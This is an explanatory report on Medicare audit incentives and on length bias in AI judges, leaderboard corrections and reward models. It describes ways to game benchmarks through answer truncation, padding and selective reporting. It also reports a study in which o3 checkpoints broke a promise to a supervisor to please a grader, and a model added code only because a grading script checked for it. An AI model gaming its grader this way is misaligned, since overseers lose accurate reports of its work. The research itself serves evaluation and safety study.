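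The flat cut worked better for hospitals than it does for insurers because the effect of better coding leveled off. MedPAC estimated that better recording added 3.5 percent to case mix in 2008, 2.7 percent in 2009 and 0.8 percent in 2010. Once most hospitals have improved their records, a single permanent cut can stay accurate for years, and it becomes less unfair to the remaining hospitals as they catch up.

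### Auditors paid a share of what they recover

Recovery audit contractors are private firms that review claims for Medicare and keep part of the money they recover. They began working nationwide in 2009, each in its own region. In 2011, Medicare let them start reclaiming payments for unnecessary hospital admissions, and the amount they reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012.

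Short stays were the main concern. The payment usually doesn't depend on how long a patient stays, so admitting someone for one night can be very profitable. The auditors' software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then read the patient's record. In 2011, 57 percent of these reviews found no error, 37 percent found an overpayment and 6 percent found an underpayment. A hospital that had been overpaid had to return the money but paid no fine. The auditing firm received between 9 and 12.5 percent of the returned money.

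The effect of such audits on hospitals is difficult to measure because auditors choose hospitals where they expect to find errors. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023) avoids this problem by comparing hospitals on either side of the borders between audit regions. Some audit firms were far more aggressive than others. They audited 1.44 percent of 2011 admissions at one Oklahoma hospital, compared with an average of 5.42 percent at Kansas hospitals within 100 miles of it.

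Shi followed 510 such hospitals from 2007 to 2015 and compared each with its neighbors across the border. She predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rates of other hospitals in the same state, to exclude differences caused by the hospital's own conduct. Before 2011, admissions at heavily and lightly audited hospitals followed similar trends.

Hospitals where auditors reviewed one percentage point more of the 2011 admissions had 1.1 percent fewer admissions that year and 1.9 percent fewer in 2012. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6 percent in 2012, while longer stays barely changed. Medicare had singled out short stays as wasteful, so this pattern makes it more likely that the audits caused the drop.

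Shi's estimates for later years are less certain. Total admissions appear to have stayed low after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014, but those results are not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for short stays, which were still 2.4 percent lower in 2014.

### Savings, deterrence and compliance costs

The table shows the effect per hospital, by 2015, of one additional percentage point of auditing in 2011. Many hospitals appealed, and in 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the money to those that dropped their appeals. Shi calculated the results both with this settlement, assuming that Medicare returned 68 percent, and without it.

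| | With the settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid to auditors | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments recovered | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from admissions that no longer happened | about $1.85 million | about $1.85 million |
| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

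In either case, most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients. Shi's results imply that the audits saved Medicare about $9.3 billion from 2011 to 2015 if they are extended to all hospitals, which requires strong assumptions.

The return of $24 to $29 leaves out what hospitals spent on compliance, about $455,000 each. With those costs added to the auditors' fees, Medicare still saved between $3.80 and $4.70 for every dollar the two sides spent.

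Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 and then returned roughly to normal, even though the audits continued. Shi concludes that most of the spending went on one-time investments and little on responding to auditors. Some hospitals bought software that checks, while the patient is still being assessed, whether an admission would meet Medicare's rules. In 2012, hospitals with an audit rate one percentage point higher were 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade this software.

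The audits may have reduced coding inflation too. Hospitals that faced heavier auditing recorded fewer diagnoses per admission, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker.

### Effects on patients

Shi separately checked whether patients suffered by comparing those who arrived at the emergency department just before midnight with those who arrived just after. In 2013, Medicare barred the auditors from challenging the need for any stay that lasted past two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival. A patient who arrived at 1 a.m. had to stay 22 hours longer to reach the second midnight than one who arrived at 11 p.m., so auditors could challenge more of the stays that began just after midnight.

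In Florida, the admission rate for patients who arrived in the three hours after midnight fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to the rate for those who arrived in the three hours before. The after-midnight patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even those of medium severity, whose chance of admission fell by up to a quarter.

This is good evidence that the audits didn't harm these patients, but most of them stayed in the hospital. The share kept under observation, which Medicare treats as outpatient care, rose by the same 0.7 points, and the share sent home didn't change. The result therefore shows that observation can safely replace some admissions, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when a hospital turns a patient away. The Florida data also don't record deaths, although Shi found no increase in deaths in a less reliable analysis of Medicare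 claims.

### Objections to paying auditors by results

A contractor paid this way has a reason to deny doubtful claims. Suppose a firm earns 10 percent of a $6,000 payment if its denial stands, and the denial has a 40 percent chance of surviving appeal. The denial earns the firm $240 on average, so it is profitable if the remaining work costs less than that, even though it will probably be overturned. Losing the fee on appeal discourages the weakest denials, but the firm doesn't pay for the hospital's appeal.

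Hindsight makes wrongful denials more likely. A doctor who admits a patient with chest pain doesn't know whether it is harmless, but an auditor reads the record knowing that the patient went home the next day. Most reviews found nothing wrong, yet hospitals still had to supply records for them. Small and rural hospitals faced more audits than others in their regions.

Medicare paused the program in 2014 after hospitals complained. A settlement that year resolved many pending appeals without establishing which denials had been wrong. Hospitals that settled could recover part of the disputed money even if they would have lost their appeals, while those with strong cases had to accept less than they were owed or keep waiting. The two-midnight rule gave doctors a clearer standard, but it also protected unnecessary stays that were long enough to meet it.

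Audits of hospital stays resumed in late 2015 under tighter limits. According to MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), CMS now chooses the auditors' topics, which are currently narrow, such as billing for drugs from multidose vials. The auditors identified $227.8 million in savings in 2024, less than a tenth of what they reclaimed from hospitals in 2012. Narrow topics make wrongful denials less likely, but they also give hospitals little reason to fear an audit of most of their claims.

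CMS has tried other ways to spare honest providers. In a trial with rehabilitation hospitals, reviewers first check every claim, before or after the hospital submits it. Hospitals that follow the rules for six months can then choose spot checks of 5 percent of their claims. In 2026, CMS also began a six-state trial called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help review selected services, such as steroid injections for back pain, before Medicare pays for them. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they too have a reason to deny doubtful claims. CMS adjusts that share based on their performance, including how providers rate the process.

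### How hospitals responded to the threat of review

Officials judged the hospital audits by the payments they recovered, a measure that left out most of the savings Shi estimated. CMS's figures for its audits of insurers also count only recoveries, and no comparable study measures how many unsupported diagnoses insurers stop submitting because an audit might find them. The $9 billion a year that CMS hopes to collect could therefore considerably understate the benefit of the insurer audits.

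Shi's ratio of deterrence to recoveries may not carry over to insurers, however, because an unnecessary admission costs a hospital money. If Medicare pays $6,000 for a stay that costs $4,000 to provide, the hospital gains $2,000 if it keeps the payment and loses $4,000 if an auditor takes it back. On average, the stay stops being profitable once the chance of losing the payment reaches one in three. An insurer that repays the money it received for an unsupported diagnosis has no comparable loss, because the diagnosis cost almost nothing to submit.

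Most hospitals faced a risk far below one in three, since auditors reviewed only 4 percent of admissions at the program's peak. Fear of losing payments probably explains only part of the response. Admissions took about two years to fall fully, while other researchers have found that crackdowns on Medicare fraud reduce spending almost at once. Shi takes the slower decline as a sign that hospitals had made some of these unnecessary admissions unknowingly and needed time to improve their decisions. An insurer that submits unsupported diagnoses by mistake might respond the same way, but one that knowingly profits from them would have less reason to change.

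## Length correction on the AlpacaEval leaderboard

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard for AI chatbots that corrects each model's score for the length of its answers. Its developers added this covariate correction in 2024, after finding that a model could score nearly three times as high when asked for detailed answers as when asked for brief ones. The size of the correction depends on how long a model's answers are and how much that length seems to have raised its score.

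### How long answers raised the score

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. An AI judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50 percent against itself.

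The developers randomized the order of the two answers from the start, but they did not correct for length because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, the bias toward length was easy to exploit. Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9 percent when it was asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was asked for detail. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7 percent with an ordinary prompt to 24.4 percent when it was asked for detail, which put it ahead of the original GPT-4.

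### The formula, term by term

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = (*θₘ* − *θ_b*) + *φₘ* · tanh(Δ*L*/*s*) + (*ψₘ* − *ψ_b*) · *γₓ*

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where effects can be added. Zero means a 50 percent chance of winning, and 1 means about 73 percent.

The model term, *θₘ* − *θ_b*, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline.

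In the length term, Δ*L* is the difference in length between the two answers and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. The coefficient *φₘ* measures how strongly length is associated with winning for this model.

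The instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at anything else. In this term, *γₓ* is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and the *ψ* values determine how much that difficulty affects the comparison between the two models.

After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, recalculates the model's chance of winning on each instruction and averages the results. The average estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

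Suppose a model has a general advantage of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its answer to an instruction of average difficulty is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.61, which gives a log-odds of 0.21, or a 55 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40 percent.

Dubois and colleagues fit the length coefficient separately for each model, so two models with equally long answers can receive very different corrections. If the model in the example had a length coefficient of only 0.2 and the same 55 percent chance of winning, the correction would lower that chance to 51 percent. On the March 2024 leaderboard, Mistral Large and Guanaco 7B had almost the same average answer length (1,362 and 1,364 characters), but the correction raised Mistral Large from 21.4 to 32.7 percent and left Guanaco at 2.9 percent. Guanaco's low score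 explains only part of the difference, since the same shift in log-odds would have raised it to about 5 percent.

Separate fitting also means that adding a model doesn't change the other models' published scores. The evaluator estimates instruction difficulty once, from all models together, and then reuses those values. A developer who pads answers on AlpacaEval can therefore take another model's rank but can't lower its win rate. A refitted flat cut, by contrast, lowers honest actors' scores when others inflate theirs.

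### What the correction changed

The table shows win rates in percent for four models under each prompt.

| Model | Brief | Brief, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
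| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. It was less successful for Claude 2.1, which could still gain 5 points by giving more detail, down from 8.7 before the correction. Across all the models tested, the typical variation between prompts fell from about 25 percent of the average score to 10 percent. Some of the remaining gain from giving more detail may be deserved, because a more detailed answer can be more useful.

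Concise models moved up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with the baseline's 2,049, nearly doubled its win rate and rose 20 places. Three open models, whose answers averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters, each fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that developers of open models may have been optimizing for AlpacaEval, and that the results are consistent with those models exploiting its length bias.

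The corrected ranking also agreed better with human judgment. Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's ranking wasn't corrected for length at the time, so it included any preference its voters had for long answers. Removing the effect of length from the AI judge's scores still brought them closer to those votes, which suggests that the judge favored long answers more than people did.

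### Simpler corrections for length

Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. The length-normalized score is the win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. The length-balanced score is the average of two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers.

| Score | Variation between prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncating answers |
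|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score is easy to manipulate because a few answers can decide half of it. Suppose a developer cuts 800 of the 805 answers to a few characters, and all 800 lose. If the other five are longer than the baseline's and win, the uncorrected win rate is 0.6 percent, but the length-balanced score is 50 percent.

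Length normalization is a stronger alternative. It only requires dividing by a function of length, and truncating responses raised scores less than half as much under it as under the regression. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it performed better on the other two measures and because its results still behave like win rates. The baseline always scores 50 percent against itself, and if one model scores 30 percent against a second, the second scores 70 percent against the first. Length normalization doesn't generally preserve these properties.

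### How developers could still game the score

In the truncation test, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent, but an early version of the correction raised it to 25.9 percent. The short answers lost and the full-length ones did well, so the regression attributed the losses to length. Setting the length difference to zero then removed most of those losses.

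The final version adds regularization, a penalty for large values of *φₘ*. The regression then attributes poor results to the model first and uses length to explain only what is left. The penalty reduced the score of the truncated answers to 12.2 percent and had almost no effect on the scores of ordinary models.

The corrected score of 12.2 percent is still more than three times the judge's original score, but truncation on this scale would have been a bad strategy for GPT-4's developer. Three versions of GPT-4 had corrected scores between 30.2 and 38.1 percent without truncation. Truncating only the answers most likely to lose might work better, because it would sacrifice few wins and the correction could still attribute the losses to length.

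Researchers later found that even answers with no relevant content could win on automatic leaderboards of this kind.

Another weakness is that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate how the model would have done in them.

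The penalty that protects against truncation could make this problem worse. If a model pads every answer by a similar amount, the regression can't separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its length. The penalty shrinks the length coefficient, which shifts credit toward quality, so the model could keep much of its undeserved credit. In principle, padding every answer is therefore safer for a developer than padding only some.

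D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected a case of this in their own results. They trained the same small model in 20 ways, and one version wrote answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its corrected AlpacaEval score rose by 7.0 points, but its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, rose by at most 2.5. Another version gained 7.7 points on MixEval-Hard but only 5.1 on AlpacaEval. The evidence is weak because the two versions were much closer on a later edition of MixEval-Hard, where they gained 5.1 and 6.0 points.

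They suggest asking a model for shorter or longer answers whenever its usual answers vary too little in length. This would provide the comparisons missing from the regression, but the evaluator would have to pay for hundreds more answers and judgments.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models by the length-controlled win rate. The models that Dubois and colleagues tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the score to compare training methods. In *AdaDPO* (2026), for example, a new method beat an older one in 13 of 16 settings on the corrected score but in only 9, barely more than half, on the uncorrected one.

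Other benchmarks also correct for length. Arena-Hard-v2, which also uses an AI judge, has a built-in length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used it to compare ways of training models to write concisely.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters can favor long answers too. In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS) introduced a correction called style control. Chatbot Arena normally gives each model a strength score and uses the difference between two models' scores to predict the chance that one beats the other. Style control adds terms to this calculation for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect.

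The correction uses the length difference as a share of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore has little effect between answers of 500 and 520 tokens and a much larger effect between answers of 20 and 40. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

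Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each. This makes a model that always writes long answers less of a problem, because the effect of length on votes can be estimated from other models' answers. But the shared coefficient applies the same average adjustment for length to every model, even one whose long answers contain more useful information than most. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may be penalizing some real quality, since step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. It is unclear whether any formula can separate quality from length, and the same problem arises with AI judges.

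Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents with and without style control, and the code that calculates them is public, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking without style control became the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A length coefficient estimated for one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

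Leaderboards keep adding traits to correct for. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in which it had shown answers from two models instead of one. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and any model from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias.

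Each of these corrections depends on someone noticing a bias and measuring it, but some gaming can't be detected from the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents how companies tested undisclosed versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and reported scores selectively. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. Style control can't correct this if all ten versions write in the same style.

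Arena still lets companies test unreleased models under code names. Since September 2025, it has labeled the score of a model tested this way "preliminary" until the public version has received enough new votes. New votes are a better remedy than another term in the formula because the company chooses which version to release before users cast them.

### Length bias in reward models

A leaderboard correction comes too late to affect how a model was trained. *Pinned and Still Unstable* points out that AlpacaEval's correction adjusts the overall win rate but changes none of the judge's individual verdicts. A developer who trains a new model on an AI judge's verdicts therefore passes the judge's length bias on to that model, even without meaning to game anything.

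*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that the length correction is the likely reason a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored poorly on AlpacaEval. That model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on preferences from a simple rule based on model size.

Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers so that the chatbot learns to produce higher-scoring ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

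All five reward models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. The oldest usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was long, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer ones sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias toward long answers and apparently overcorrected.

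Fein and colleagues partly corrected length bias inside the reward models. They compared a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer, for wordy and concise correct answers. The average difference gave them a direction associated with length, and they removed that component from the activations before the model calculated its reward. The method can correct a bias toward long or short answers, and nobody has to specify how reward depends on length.

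In the oldest reward model, the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five models each had to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but average accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues consider any loss of less than five points acceptable. That threshold is generous, since five points separate the top five reward models on that benchmark.

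The same approach failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models favored that answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Removing the direction associated with agreement also made them less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right. Length seems to be one of the easier biases to remove, so success with it is weak evidence that a covariate correction would work for others.

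### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A model can also learn during training to pay attention to the grader itself, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

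To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the copies' behavior differed, the more it depended on what they believed the grader wanted.

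The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without the usual safety training. At an earlier stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40 percent of the time, and the other copy did so 24 percent of the time. At a late stage, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The late model already broke its promise about as often before it read any documents. Its new beliefs therefore didn't make it less honest, but it became much more honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty. The early model broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, possibly because both sets mentioned honesty often.

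Tests of coding style showed a similar trend. Across 14 evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, for example on whether to use double quotation marks. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users' preferences against developers'. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and none tested answer length.

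Length corrections leave the judge's other biases in place, so reward-seeking could make them less effective. Someone trying to game a leaderboard has to find those biases by trial and error, but a reward-seeking model might look for them on its own. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model found a grading script in its working files and added unrelated code only because the script checked for it.

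## When a length correction makes an AI judge less accurate

A length correction can take away credit a good answer deserved. AlpacaEval's correction brought its ranking closer to human votes, but the same approach can fail with another judge or task. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a covariate correction on fifteen AI judges. It helped five cheap judges find the best answers and made little difference to most of the stronger ones. It lowered accuracy on two other sets of answers, where longer ones ranked higher. They also proved that an evaluator can't tell which of these results to expect from comparisons between answers, however many there are.

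### Why comparisons can't separate quality from bias

Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer makes six statements, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half the answers are brief, and the others add an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement. Five answers in each set are fully correct, and the test measures recall, the share of those five that end up in the top five.

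The judge sees answer *a* first and answer *b* second. The model predicts its choice as follows:

log-odds that *a* wins = (*θₐ* − *θ_b*) + *c* · (*xₐ* − *x_b*) + *κ*

Here *θ* is an answer's quality, and *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a brief one. The bias coefficient *c* is the undeserved credit for elaboration, and *κ* is the advantage of being shown first.

The table gives two explanations of the same verdicts on four invented answers, with *κ* set to zero.

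| | Biased judge | Unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bias coefficient | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Quality of A (brief) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Quality of B (brief) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quality of C (elaborate) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Quality of D (elaborate) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Log-odds that A beats C | 3.0 − 2.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 |
| Chance that A beats C | 38% | 38% |
| Chance that A beats D | 62% | 62% |
| Chance that C beats D | 73% | 73% |

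The second explanation adds 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracts 1 from the bias coefficient. These changes cancel when an elaborate answer is compared with a brief one. When two elaborate answers are compared, both have gained 1, so the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons between brief answers don't change. Every prediction therefore stays the same, as it would with any amount in place of 1, but the best answer changes from A to C.

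The position term doesn't have this problem. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and an advantage for the first answer shows up as a disagreement between the two verdicts.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help separate a judge's bias from the quality of the answers. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of answers, the largest with 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest. For every bias coefficient they tried, they could adjust the quality scores to fit the verdicts equally well. They acknowledge that statisticians have known about this kind of problem for decades, but evaluators still report corrected scores as if they had measured the bias.

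AlpacaEval's regression estimates one quality term per model from hundreds of answers of varying length, so it avoids this exact problem, but it can still treat useful detail as bias.

### What the correction assumes

The calculation still produces a single answer because it includes a prior, a starting assumption that very large values of quality or bias are unlikely. Among explanations that fit the verdicts equally well, the prior selects one in which quality is almost unrelated to elaboration.

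The judge's verdicts in the table average 3.0 for the elaborate answers and 2.0 for the brief ones. The correction treats nearly all of this gap as bias and therefore ranks A above C. If the judge was unbiased, C was the best answer and the correction wrongly demoted it.

The gap can also be partly real. Suppose the elaborate answers are better by *g* on average and the judge adds an undeserved *c*, so their scores are *c* too high relative to the brief answers. Subtracting the whole gap, *c* + *g*, leaves them *g* too low. On average, the correction therefore reduces the error if *g* is smaller than *c* and increases it if *g* is larger.

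In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction also helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually did harm. It began to do harm at a correlation of 0.22 when the bias coefficient was 0.5, and at 0.60 when the coefficient was 3. The threshold also varied with the number of answers in the set, from 0.22 for 15 answers to 0.52 for 60. An evaluator can't use any of these numbers as a cutoff without trusted labels, because calculating the correlation requires knowing how good the answers are.

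### Results for fifteen judges

In the Moon test, elaboration was unrelated to quality by design, so the correction's assumption held.

| Judge | Sets of answers | Estimated bias coefficient | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
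| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven stronger judges | 1 to 3 each | 0.05 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first five judges gained 0.20 to 0.32, so one or two more of the five best answers reached the top five. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant on their own. With five sets of answers, the test that Xu and colleagues used can't produce a *p*-value below 0.063, however large the gain. The average gain across the five judges was 0.24 and clearly significant, but that average covers only judges with a clear bias toward elaboration.

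The correction can also lower recall when there is little bias to remove. Recall fell slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a mild bias toward brief answers, and from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge with no bias.

A much simpler method worked equally well. Xu and colleagues subtracted the part of each uncorrected score that elaboration predicted, and average recall for the five biased judges was 0.85 with either method. Showing each pair in both orders and taking the majority verdict left recall at 0.61, because it corrects only for position.

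The correction could make cheap judges more useful. GPT-4o-mini with the correction reached a recall of 0.89 for about 1.4 cents per set, while GPT-5.1 reached 0.93 for 28 cents. But 0.89 was GPT-4o-mini's best result at any number of comparisons, and its recall with all 870 comparisons was only 0.76.

The seven stronger judges had perfect recall from the start, so the test couldn't show any improvement. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, judged only one set each. Other evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a length bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other and a fair judge would have called a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer answer by 40 percentage points and Llama 3.3 70B by 44. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter answer by 12 points.

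*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. That is weak evidence that the judges are unbiased, because real answers mix empty elaboration, padding and useful detail, and their effects can cancel out in a single correlation. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.010, yet in the tests by Xu and colleagues it always chose the elaborate version when two answers had the same content, and it marked down obvious padding.

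### Results on LLMBar, SummEval and Nectar

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Experts agreed on the better answer in 94 percent of cases. In the 134 pairs of its Neighbor set, the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction and usually comes from a stronger writer, so it tends to look more polished. Zeng and colleagues then kept mainly the pairs that misled judges based on ChatGPT.

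When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, correcting for length and formatting raised its agreement with the human labels on the Neighbor set from 0.58 to 0.86. Its agreement on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. But Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit this correction, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator could have found the correction from the judge's verdicts alone.

The Neighbor set is also unusually easy to correct for length. The better answer was longer in only 13 percent of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would score about 0.87 without a judge. The improvement confirms that GPT-4o-mini gave long answers too much credit on these pairs, but the corrected score of 0.86 is weak evidence of how well the model can judge quality.

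SummEval contains machine-written summaries of articles that people scored for quality. Longer summaries tended to score higher, presumably because they covered more of the article. The length correction treated this as bias, and recall of the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. Xu and colleagues give the number of articles as 20 in one place and 100 in another, so it's unclear how precise this result is.

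The correction also lowered recall from 0.58 to 0.52 on Nectar, where the test was to find the best two of seven answers to each prompt. This drop is weaker evidence of harm because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which itself ranks detailed answers higher. The corrected ranking could have moved further from GPT-4's ranking without moving further from what people would prefer.

### Showing the same content in short and long form

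One remedy is to have the judge compare a brief and an elaborate version of the same content. If the two versions are equal in quality, quality cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the bias coefficient and the position term.

Suppose a judge chooses the elaborate version 80 percent of the time when it comes first and 65 percent when it comes second. In log-odds, these are about 1.4 and 0.6. Their average, 1.0, is the bias coefficient, and half their difference, 0.4, is the advantage of coming first. The evaluator can then subtract 1.0 from the scores of elaborate answers without assuming that brief answers are at least as good.

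Xu and colleagues tested this with four judges. With eight texts in two versions each, the verdicts were about 49,000 times as likely under the best estimate of the bias coefficient as under the worst value they tried within one unit of it. The ratio was far higher with 40 texts. When they analyzed the same verdicts without including in the model which versions belonged together, every value of the coefficient fit equally well.

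The evaluator has to be able to produce a short and a long version of the same answer. This is easy if the evaluator writes the test answers, but a leaderboard receives finished answers from other companies' models. Another model could shorten or expand them, but it might add errors or leave out something important.

The method also depends on the two versions being equally good. Adding an empty clause is unlikely to improve an answer, but a worked example might make it much clearer. If the evaluator treats the versions with and without the example as equal, the method counts the example's value as bias.

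### Using trusted labels to decide when to correct

Human judgments can show whether an AI judge's preference is justified. On 30 pairs with the same content, Soumik found that two people preferred the version with headings, lists and similar formatting 57 percent of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time, so most of that preference was probably bias.

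Xu and colleagues check the length correction against a small number of pairs with trusted labels, which come from people or a stronger judge. The evaluator enables the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tested this check 6,000 times for each number of labels, drawing new labels 100 times from each of 60 sets of answers.

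| Trusted labels | Correction enabled when it would help | Correction wrongly enabled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions |
| 10 | 34% | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 |

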